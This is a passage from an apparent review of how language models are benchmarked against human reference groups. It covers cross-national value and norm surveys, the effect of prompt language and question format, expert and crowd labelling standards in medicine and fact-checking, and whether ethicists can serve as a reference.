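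Tests of AI models still use such figures. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published human averages in the ultimatum game and several other games. In the ultimatum game, only one model's average offer was close enough to 40% to count as a match. Three models that offered between 20% and 22% and one that offered 60% counted as misses, although averages in some of the 15 small-scale societies were not far from theirs.

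That weakens the conclusion that those models are unlike people, though it doesn't show that they are like the Machiguenga, since very different reasoning can produce the same average. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that the human figures come overwhelmingly from WEIRD samples, mainly university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, and that a model could fail to match them without being unlike people in general.

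### GPT and the World Values Survey

Atari and colleagues tested whose answers are most similar to a language model's. They asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, trust and politics, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then compared GPT's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables.

GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The researchers then correlated GPT's answers with each country's average answers across all the questions. This correlation was lower for countries culturally more distant from the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 countries with a distance score).

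Culture may not be the whole explanation. Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly with a country's human development and income per person (r = 0.85 for each). Rich and poor countries also differ in religion, schooling and the amount of text their people put online, and a few dozen countries are not enough to separate these influences.

GPT was closest to WEIRD countries, but this doesn't mean that it answers like an American. The researchers condensed the survey answers into a smaller number of underlying dimensions, and on two of the first 20, GPT was an outlier from all the human populations, including those in WEIRD countries.

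Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, people say which two of three things belong together, such as shampoo, hair and beard. WEIRD participants more often pair hair with beard, which are the same kind of thing, while others more often pair hair with shampoo, which people use together. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other, GPT listed ways "an average person" might complete the sentence "I am…". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, while people elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles. So GPT gave WEIRD answers both for itself and for the average person, even though most people are not WEIRD.

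### Errors of size and errors of pattern

A model can be wrong about cultural differences in two ways. It can get their size wrong, so that societies look too similar or too different, or it can get their pattern wrong, so that it misjudges which societies are stricter. Suppose people in three countries rate a behaviour −1, 0 and 1 on average:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Correlation with people | Spread compared with people's | Average error |
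|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 100% | 1.33 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 0.67 |

Model 1 gets the pattern of differences between the countries right but not their size, and multiplying its answers by 2.5 would correct them completely. Model 2 reverses the pattern, so although its differences are the right size, rescaling them without changing their direction would not correct them. It does worse than model 3, which treats all three countries as the same.

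Many studies use neither measure. Like Atari and colleagues, they take one country at a time and correlate the model's answers with people's answers across many questions. That correlation can be very high for a model that knows nothing about how countries differ. Here is a model that gives two countries identical answers:

| | Country A | Country B | Model, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
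| Reading on a bus | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Kissing in a park | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Laughing at a funeral | −2.0 | −1.6 | −1.8 |

The correlation is 0.98 in each country, mainly because people everywhere share judgments such as that laughing suits a party better than a funeral. But a visitor couldn't use the model to find out whether kissing in a park would cause offence in country B.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

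Eriksson and colleagues separated these errors in a test published in September 2026. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 scenarios paired each of 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing and eating, with each of 10 situations. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average rating for every scenario in each named society five times.

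| | Range over the four models |
|---|---|
| Correlation across scenarios, within a society | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Correlation across societies, for a scenario | 0.23 to 0.33 |
| Spread between societies, compared with the survey's | 43% to 49% |

The first row alone overstates how well the models captured everyday norms around the world. The second row shows that they only weakly tracked which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, and the third shows that they made societies look less than half as different as the survey did. Chance error in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raised the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40, and the spread to between 47% and 54%.

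A general tendency to avoid extreme ratings also doesn't explain why the models' ratings differed less between countries than people's did. Within a society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios at least a third wider than people did, exaggerating the contrast between good and bad behaviour.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the models should simply have made the differences bigger. If a model's estimates have r as their correlation with the true averages and k times the true spread, and it has the overall level right, then

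squared error, compared with giving every society the same correct average = 1 + k² − 2rk

For a scenario with GPT-5's average figures (r = 0.27, k = 0.49), this comes to about 0.98. Giving GPT-5 the name of the society would therefore reduce its squared error by only about 2%. Stretching its differences to their full size (k = 1) would raise the figure to 1.46, which is much worse than ignoring the society. The error is lowest when k equals r, so GPT-5's differences were already too large for such a weak correlation, and their poor pattern is a more serious fault than their reduced size.

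The models were much more accurate for some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. In general, models were more accurate about behaviours that people objected to as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, which gives models more text to learn from, but caution that 15 behaviours are too few to be sure of this. A travel app might reasonably rely on such a model for advice about kissing in public, but not about talking in a library.

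The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, a pattern similar to the gradient in *Which Humans?*. Most of this relationship disappeared, and all of it in some models, when the researchers controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its average ratings varied between scenarios. The smaller errors may therefore not come from better knowledge of rich countries, although development, unusual norms and variation in ratings overlap too much to separate their effects cleanly. The same doubt applies to the earlier GPT result, because any model will tend to correlate better with a country whose answers are typical.

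The comparison with individuals also changes outside the United States. In the American study described earlier, GPT-4.5 came closer to the group's average ratings than any of the 555 participants. Here, three of the models came closer to a society's average than between 46% and 58% of its respondents, when results were averaged across societies, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. The figure ranged from 2% to 99% across societies. As in the American study, the comparison favours the models, which only had to predict the average.

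One weakness of the test is its use of convenience samples, in which about 70% of participants were students and the average age was 28. But students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 about "university students" instead of "people" raised its correlation across societies only from 0.28 to 0.30. National averages for three values in the same survey also agreed fairly well with those from representative surveys (r = 0.73 to 0.85). These checks make it unlikely that the samples explain most of the low correlation across societies, but there is no representative survey of everyday norms in 90 countries to confirm this.

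### What a model assumes when nobody names a country

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the four models for ratings without naming a society. Three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's answers were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second.

The match with real Americans was weaker. When the researchers ranked the 90 surveyed societies by how closely their answers matched each model's defaults, the United States placed between 4th and 24th. The default answers therefore reflected the models' version of American norms, which was partly wrong. A company that tested such a model only in the United States couldn't assume it was accurate even about Americans.

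### Naming a country

The simplest way to try to correct a model's default is to tell it which country to answer for. Tao, Viberg and colleagues tried this in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) with five versions of GPT released between 2020 and 2024. They used ten survey questions that place a country on a map with two axes, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. Each model answered first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories.

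Naming the country in the prompt brought the three newest models closer to people in 71% to 81% of the places tested. For GPT-4o, the average distance on the map fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland, which it had matched almost perfectly without the instruction, rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The match also got worse for Switzerland and Taiwan. A developer who added the user's country to every prompt would have improved the match for most countries but worsened it for some that the model already represented well.

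These models are now old, and the test used only ten questions. Later work with more questions still found a strong default in models' answers. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) put 63 survey questions to ten models. Asking for a country's perspective moved the answers towards that country's, but all the models remained biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every dimension. A country will then seem well represented if its people's answers happen to be near the middle too. The study therefore takes into account how far a model's answers for each country are from the global average, as well as how far they are from the survey results.

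A model's training data may contain very little text about a small society. To compensate, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, searched the web for descriptions of six small-scale societies, including the Machiguenga, and gave GPT-3.5 a profile of each. Simulated members of these societies then played the ultimatum game and similar games. The researchers report that the results qualitatively resembled those of real people where data existed. This is weak evidence, because the training data or the search results may well have included anthropologists' published accounts of the same experiments. Nobody had tested the Yanomami in these games, so their simulated answers could not be checked. The researchers recommend using the method to plan fieldwork but not to replace it, which seems right.

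### Changing the language

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, which covered eleven languages, naming a country in an English prompt did more to align a model's answers with the values of people there than translating the question did. Doing both was no better than naming the country in English. One might expect translation to do more, since the Danish text a model learned from, for example, was mostly written by Danes.

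Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that whether models are closest to US opinion depends on the language of the prompt. They asked nine models to imagine the views of ten random people on various topics, without naming a country, and compared the shares in favour with survey data. In English and Portuguese, every model was closer to the United States than to the other countries where people speak the language. This was true of only one model in Danish and none in Dutch. Dutch and Danish text comes mostly from one country each, which may give a model clearer information about local values. But all four languages are European, so this explanation needs testing on languages such as Japanese and Swahili.

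A model's correlation with people should be compared with the correlation between groups of people. The best models reached about 0.7, while the countries' own survey results mostly correlated with each other at between 0.7 and 0.95. A model could therefore score about as well for one country by copying the answers of another.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether various acts can be justified, using the languages in which each country's people had taken the survey. The answers varied with language, but they made WEIRD countries and the rest of the world look more alike than they really are. Differences within each group were about as large as the real ones or slightly larger.

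The model's errors varied by topic. On cheating and bribery, it condemned almost everything in every language, more strictly than people do. On subjects such as abortion and divorce, its answers clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, it exaggerated the differences between countries. Averaging over all topics would have hidden part of this pattern. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, and newer ones may have other faults, but a single score for "cultural alignment" would hide those too.

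Translation can also create differences that have nothing to do with culture. Suppose a model uses the top of a rating scale more often in Turkish than in German. Asking about Turkey in Turkish and Germany in German would then make Turks look more permissive, whatever they think. To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues asked about each of four countries (Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey) in all four countries' languages.

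When the prompts were in each country's own language instead of English, Claude Opus 4.6's differences between countries grew from 41% to 80% of the size found in surveys. But they matched the pattern of the surveyed differences no better, so a researcher who measured only their size would have reported a large improvement. Two of the four models did match the surveyed pattern more closely in the local languages.

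In a wider comparison of 16 societies, using local languages raised the average correlation across societies by a modest 0.04 to 0.12. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic. When many countries share a language, a model can't identify the user's country from the language alone.

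### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Surveys measure people's general values, but the people who run a website need to know how particular comments are judged. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate the offensiveness of English comments on a five-point scale. At least three people from each of eight world regions rated each of the 4,554 comments, so differences between regions can't be due to the regions having rated different comments. Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different ratings.

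The raters also completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. Davani and colleagues sorted the raters into six groups whose members had similar moral values, and found that each region had a different mix of these groups. They conclude that people's individual values shape the differences between regions. This partly fits the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues described earlier, in which concern for vulnerable people mattered more reliably than any demographic trait.

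D3CODE is good for comparing regions over many comments, but it doesn't reliably show how people in one region judge a single comment, because a comment may have as few as three raters from each region. The researchers also chose comments likely to divide people, so the dataset probably exaggerates how often regions would disagree about ordinary comments.

All the comments were in English, and the study accepted only people who reported a high level of English. Such people are unlikely to be typical of Egypt or China. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in China and its neighbours. Raters in some regions may have been more willing to admit confusion, since it's hard to believe that Americans understood the comments less well. If so, others guessed, and their guesses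 remain in the data as if they were opinions.

### Do survey-style results hold up?

A more basic objection is that a model's answers to survey questions may reflect the questionnaire more than any lasting property of the model. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the order of the options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore have changed which country a model seemed to resemble just by listing "strongly disagree" first.

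The same paper tests two further assumptions. The first is that a model that resembles a culture on a few issues also resembles it on others. When the researchers grouped countries and models using only some of the survey's dimensions, the results were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions they chose. The second is that prompts can reliably make a model take on a country's perspective. Even with optimised prompts, the models' answers were erratic and unlike those of people.

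They also found that an earlier result about how models value lives in different countries did not hold when indifference was an allowed answer. Forcing a choice can make a model, like a human rater, appear to have a preference it doesn't have.

This confirms a 2024 warning from Röttger and colleagues, who found that small changes in wording could shift a model's stated preferences by more than the differences the researchers wanted to measure. But Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite another 2024 study in which large models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, except on controversial topics, where cultures differ most.

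People are inconsistent too, so a fair comparison would make the same changes to their questionnaire. Khan and colleagues compared the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with the shifts the same changes would cause in people. Rystrøm and colleagues came closer to a human baseline by resampling people from the survey and correlating the resulting shares across topics. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, and the models' repeated answers were generally less consistent than that.

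The objection is strongest against studies that ask a model for its own opinion, because it may not have a stable one. It is weaker against Eriksson and colleagues, who asked models to predict what people would say. They repeated part of their test with a more direct question and with a scale from 0 to 100, and in every version all four models still underestimated the differences between societies. Exact rankings of countries deserve less trust, since a small shift in scores can reorder countries that score similarly. Before publishing a ranking, researchers should at least reverse the order of the answer options, rephrase the questions and report how much the ranking changes.

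### When a nation is the wrong unit

Nearly all these studies treat a culture as a country, which Bulté and Rigouts Terryn admit is "a gross simplification". Using countries is convenient because surveys sample by country. But a country's average, like any group's, can predict one person's answer poorly. Suppose the average answer is 5 in one country and 6 in another, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country will give a higher answer than one from the second about 39% of the time. A chatbot that adjusted its answers to the user's nationality would often adjust them in the wrong direction.

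A country's average answer can also reflect either a consensus or a deep division. Rystrøm and colleagues report that about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with nearly 40% of Americans. On this question, it is fairly accurate to speak of "Danish values" but not of "American values", and a model that gave only the majority American view would misrepresent a large minority. For the United States, it may be better to group people by religion or politics than by nationality.

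National samples also obscure small societies. A model could match the Tanzanian average and still be badly wrong about the Hadza, a small group of hunter-gatherers in the north of the country. In other cases the relevant group spans several countries, as with speakers of a language, members of a religion or users of a website.

The date of the human data is also part of the reference population, because nations change. Tao and colleagues used surveys from as far back as 2005, and a model may resemble a country as it was then more closely than as it is now. Eriksson and colleagues asked their four models how norms had changed over twenty years in 26 societies. The correlation across scenarios between the models' answers and the measured change ranged from about zero for GPT-5.4 to 0.46 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

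A nation is still the right unit for rules that bind everyone in it, although local majorities may hold views that conflict with human rights. For most other purposes, researchers should first measure how much people disagree between countries and how much they disagree within them. If most of the disagreement is within countries, as it probably is for offensive comments, it's better to ask users for their views than to infer them from nationality.

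## Using experts as the reference

Researchers usually turn to experts for questions that users are poorly placed to answer, such as whether a scan shows disease or whether a news story is false. Experts can play two roles. As the standard, they supply the answers that count as correct. As a comparison level, they take the same test as the model, and researchers report who scored higher. Resnick and colleagues give the example of marking coursework, where a professor's marks could be the standard and other students' marks the comparison level.

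A test can't show that a model is better than experts if the same kind of expert both defines the correct answers and is compared with the model. For example, if doctors' opinions define the correct diagnosis, a model loses points whenever it detects something that doctors miss.

If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but nobody needs mathematicians' opinions on whether the proof is valid. Mathematicians' performance is still useful, but only for comparison with the model's.

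Experiments can provide a similar check. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, with correct answers taken from the published results. Experts answered about 20% correctly, while 15 models, all now old, scored between 14% and 26%. But the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they thought least predictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated an outcome. Despite the similar average scores, a laboratory deciding which experiments to skip would have done much better with the experts.

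### Voting and discussion in eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-point scale. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared two ways of settling disagreements between doctors. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then discussed every photograph on which they differed until they agreed on a grade. 210 photographs showed at least moderate disease according to the agreed grades.

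| Graders | Share of the 210 cases found |
|---|---|
| One retina specialist | 74% to 82% |
| Majority of the three specialists | 88% |
| One ophthalmologist from a separate group | 75% to 76% |
| Majority of the three ophthalmologists | 84% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 cases, and in 22 of them the majority had found no disease. The specialists discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so in each of those 22 cases one specialist must have seen signs of disease that the other two missed or dismissed. Discussion lets that specialist point out the signs to the other two, who would simply outvote them otherwise.

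In discussion, the specialists also found that the official definitions left grey areas, and they agreed on more precise ones. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. Another three specialists might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere, so the agreed grades are better evidence of overlooked damage than of the exact boundary between "moderate" and "severe".

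The choice of standard affected what the researchers learned about their model. Sharper images improved its detection of mild or worse disease only slightly when they scored it against the majority vote, but raised its ROC AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when they scored it against the agreed grades. A team with only majority labels could have concluded that sharper images weren't worth using.

The final model found 97% of the moderate or worse cases, more than any of the doctors. The team had set it to miss as few cases as possible, so it also raised false alarms on about 8% of the other photographs, compared with less than 1% for each specialist. Krause and colleagues reasonably describe its performance as roughly on par with the doctors'. The ophthalmologists are a fairer comparison than the specialists, who had helped set the grades used to score everyone.

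### Why physicians disagree

Discussion takes time, so larger medical tests often rely on one or two physicians per item. In HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, physicians judge whether a model's reply to a health question meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though 94% of cases had only two physicians.

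Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in labels, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to noise specific to each case. That estimate is too high, because their model also counts differences in quality between replies as noise, even when physicians agree about them. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that these differences make up more than a quarter of the 81.8%.

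Their most useful finding is that missing information went with more disagreement. Another group of physicians had classified the conversations by type of uncertainty. The graders disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, but on only 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain, the same as where nothing was uncertain. Physicians could apparently agree on how a reply should handle an open medical question, but had more trouble when they had to guess details about the patient. Adding those details should reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

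Some of the remaining disagreements may be slips, but we can't tell how many because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

Agreement also varies widely between tasks. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) tested models as graders of answers to five sets of clinical cases:

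| Cases | Physicians' agreement with each other | Best proprietary model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Grey Matters (patient management) | 95% | 84% |
| *NEJM* case conferences | 92% | 87% |
| Emergency room | 88% | 91% |
| *NEJM* Healer | 77% | 82% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% |

A fixed pass mark of 80% would be too low for the first task and impossible for any of these models to reach on the last. The right-hand column also overstates the models' performance, because it shows only the best of three scores on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% on the landmark cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 reached only 28% to 30%. A hospital that used one model for every task would get worse results than the column shows.

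The review procedure can itself produce very high agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, physicians reviewed grading criteria that a colleague had already selected and edited. They agreed 93.7% of the time, but kappa was near zero because they approved almost everything. The paper sensibly treats the high agreement as a sign that the first physician did good work, not as a measure of how far independent experts would agree.

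### Fact-checkers and crowds

Professional fact-checkers disagree too. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three of them researched 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged. All three chose the same category for only 49% of the articles. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, or 0.56 for political articles.

The researchers also asked 1,128 Americans to rate the articles from the headline and opening sentence, and showed some of them the publisher's name. Among those who saw the name, the average rating of a politically balanced group of 22 correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. This was significantly higher than the correlation of 0.62 between the fact-checkers themselves, so the crowd seems to have outperformed them.

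However, the two figures aren't comparable, because the crowd was compared with the average of three fact-checkers, while each fact-checker was compared with only one other. If the three fact-checkers' ratings had about the same spread, the crowd's correlation with a single fact-checker would be roughly 0.57, which is slightly below 0.62 but still impressive for people who had read only a headline.

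Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) were more pessimistic in *Moderating with the Mob*. They asked people to judge popular articles from low-quality sites within three days of publication, often before anyone had published a fact-check. They report in *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) that one fact-checker matched the most common answer of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds that voted reached 64% at best, even when every member knew a lot about politics.

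*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) used articles from both studies and made a fairer comparison by scoring every panel, of laypeople or journalists, against one journalist outside the panel. The table shows how many laypeople it took to do as well as one, two or three journalists.

| What the laypeople did | One journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
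|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 7.7 | More than 54 | More than 54 |
| Also searched for evidence | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Also reviewed links that others had found | 3.8 | 13.6 | More than 54 |

Searching for evidence helped a lot. People who reviewed the same links agreed more, but large panels of them did worse than panels of people who searched for themselves. The researchers suggest that shared evidence led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

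The claim that 16 laypeople can beat three journalists is less well supported. When the researchers resampled the articles, 18 laypeople who had searched beat three journalists in only 66% of the samples, while 54 did so in 97%. More recruits also dropped out or failed the entry test when the task involved searching, so those who remained may have been unusually careful.

A crowd can match journalists and still be wrong. Among people who searched, it took 2.1 liberals or 5.5 conservatives to match one journalist. Liberals may have been better at recognising misleading stories, or the journalists may have shared the liberals' political bias, and the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A platform that already trusts journalists can reasonably use such a crowd to extend their work, but someone who thinks journalists are biased has no reason to trust the crowd more for agreeing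 with them.

### When laypeople outvote experts

A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single expert. Suppose two experts and three laypeople answer yes-or-no questions independently. The experts are right 90% of the time, and the laypeople only 40% because the questions tend to mislead people without training. The majority is right about 70% of the time. On about 17% of questions (0.9² × 0.6³), both experts are right but the three laypeople outvote them.

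If researchers know how often each person is right, they can weight the votes. For a person who is right with probability p, the best weight is

log(p / (1 − p))

This gives each expert a weight of about 2.2 and each layperson a weight of about −0.4. The negative weight means a layperson's "yes" is slight evidence for "no". The weighted vote gives the experts' answer when they agree, and the answer that most laypeople rejected when the experts split. It is right 93% of the time.

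Researchers rarely know these probabilities in advance. Dawid and Skene's method, mentioned earlier, estimates them from the labels. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Treat the majority answers as provisionally correct.
2. Measure how often each person agrees with the provisional answers, and turn those rates into weights.
3. Take a weighted vote to get new provisional answers, and repeat from step 2.

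With many questions of the kind above, the results would be:

| Round | Provisional answers that are right | Each expert's agreement with them | Each layperson's agreement with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 70% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 87% | 91% | 47% |
| 3 | 93% | 91% | 37% |

The experts' small lead in round 1 gives them just enough weight that two experts who agree can outvote three laypeople in round 2. The laypeople then agree with the provisional answers less than half the time, so from round 3 their votes count against the answers they choose. The full method also estimates separate error rates for "yes" and "no" questions, and assigns probabilities to the answers instead of committing to one in each round.

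This method depends on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose the three laypeople share a misconception and always give the same answer. They win every vote, so they agree with the provisional answers 100% of the time, while each expert agrees only 42% of the time. The method therefore rates the laypeople as perfect and the experts as unreliable, and its final answers are right only 40% of the time. More questions would reduce the statistical uncertainty in these ratings without correcting them. The best protection is to include some items whose answers are known from another source, such as scans with a biopsy result, and to measure each person's accuracy on those.

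Weighting by reliability also makes sense only when there is a correct answer, so it doesn't suit questions such as whether a joke is offensive.

### Are there moral experts?

It is hard to decide whether ethicists should set the standard for a model's moral answers, because no test can show which of two ethicists is right about euthanasia in the way a biopsy can show which of two doctors made the right diagnosis.

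Peter Singer argued in his 1972 essay *Moral Experts* that moral expertise is possible. He reasoned that someone who knows the relevant concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think about them, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without that knowledge and time. Training may also help people notice when their views contradict each other. The argument doesn't require ethicists to behave better than other people, just as a doctor can give good medical advice and still smoke.

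One objection to using ethicists as the reference is that they disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical theories. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* gives the example of MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist. For cases such as a patient refusing treatment, the ethicist rated how each possible response affected four duties, including justice and respect for autonomy, and then chose the right response. The program needed one definitive answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its own trainer would advise. A moral benchmark that uses one ethicist's answers as gold labels has the same limitation.

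Retina specialists disagree with one another, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a group lacks expertise. But retina specialists could settle many of their disputes by looking at the same retinal photograph again, while ethicists may still disagree even after fully understanding each other's arguments. Outsiders also have difficulty identifying the best ethicists without relying on their own moral views.

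Experiments have tested whether philosophers' moral judgments are at least more stable than other people's. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and non-philosophers moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, five people can be saved by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person, and in another, by pushing someone into its path. The order influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

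In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), the same researchers also varied the wording, describing identical outcomes as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were again no less affected than other academics. A forced pause for reflection didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who reported expertise on these issues were no less susceptible to it.

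These results are strong evidence that philosophers' verdicts on difficult dilemmas aren't especially stable. They are weaker evidence against Singer, whose argument is about conclusions people reach after gathering facts and examining arguments. A project that uses ethicists as its standard should therefore randomise the order and wording of its questions, as it would for anyone else, and collect the ethicists' reasons as well as their verdicts.

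### Perceived quality and correctness

Ethicists can also be the reference. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate moral advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. On average, participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

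This study used the opinion of ordinary readers as its standard. Even the ratings for "correct" measure only whether readers believed the advice was correct. They may have preferred clearer or warmer writing, or advice that confirmed what they already thought. Readers who could reliably recognise the right answer would also have much less need for an ethicist. Suppose 70% of readers wrongly think a person selling a house may hide a serious defect unless the buyer asks about it. Advice to keep quiet would then please most readers, and an ethicist who gave the right advice would get lower ratings.

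*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* found a similar preference. People rated a language model's moral passages better than human-written ones, though they could tell which were which, perhaps because the model's passages were so polished. The researchers doubt that this shows moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also draw standard moral distinctions without the feelings that normally accompany them.

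Both studies support the claim that people approve of the model's moral advice. To get closer to assessing whether the advice is correct, researchers could ask several ethicists with different views to review it without knowing who wrote it. The ethicists might never agree on the verdict, but they could probably agree that a piece of advice gets a fact wrong, overlooks somebody's interests or relies on an invalid argument.

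### What a report should say about its experts

The word "expert" can cover people with very different levels of experience. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, used two groups of physicians. Of the 90 in one group, 80 were residents, who are still in training, while the 45 in the other were all more senior. The paper reports automated graders' agreement with each group separately, so readers can see whether the choice of physicians affects it.

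McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people to make chemical or biological weapons. Most of its rules would suit any comparison with experts. SciPredict is a different kind of test and had no duty to follow them, but its description of the experts it used as a comparison level shows what such rules add:

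| What STREAM asks for | What SciPredict's description says |
|---|---|
| Number of people | Percentages only |
| Qualifications | 74% had doctorates, 18% master's degrees and 8% bachelor's degrees |
| Fields | 49% biology, 33% chemistry, 18% physics |
| Recruitment | Separate from the people who wrote the questions; countries listed, but not how the team found them |
| Time allowed and resources | Background information in a second round; no time limit or rules on web searches |
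| Motivation, such as payment | Nothing |

All the percentages would fit a group of 39 people, which would include only seven physicists for nine subfields of physics. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched questions to each person's area of active research, but they list zoology among the specialties of those who answered questions on particle physics. This may be a clerical error, or one person may work in both fields, but it makes the experts' score harder to interpret. The experts answered only 9% of the chemistry questions correctly, which could mean that the questions were very hard or that they were poorly matched to the experts.

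People who rush or don't care get low scores, which makes a model look better by comparison. In a test of dangerous abilities, this would exaggerate the risk. STREAM therefore asks how long people had, how long they spent and what incentives they had. It also asks for a measure of uncertainty and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test. A report with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

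When experts are the standard, STREAM calls for a report to state who graded the answers, whether the graders knew which answers came from a model, how many people graded each one, how far they agreed and how the team settled disagreements. The method of settling disagreements can change the result. In the retina study, voting missed 12% of the serious cases that discussion found. Some teams instead drop the items on which experts can't agree. The report should then give the number dropped, because these are often the hardest items, and a model may score much higher on the rest than it would have on the full set.

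## Judging the claim that a model is aligned with people

A company that calls its model "aligned with people" doesn't say which people, on which questions, by which measure or in which setting. Readers need all four details to check the claim, because changing any one of them can change the conclusion.

Which people a model is compared with matters even when the model matches a whole population exactly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do, so half of the population chooses it. A model that swaps the two groups' answers also gives 50% overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

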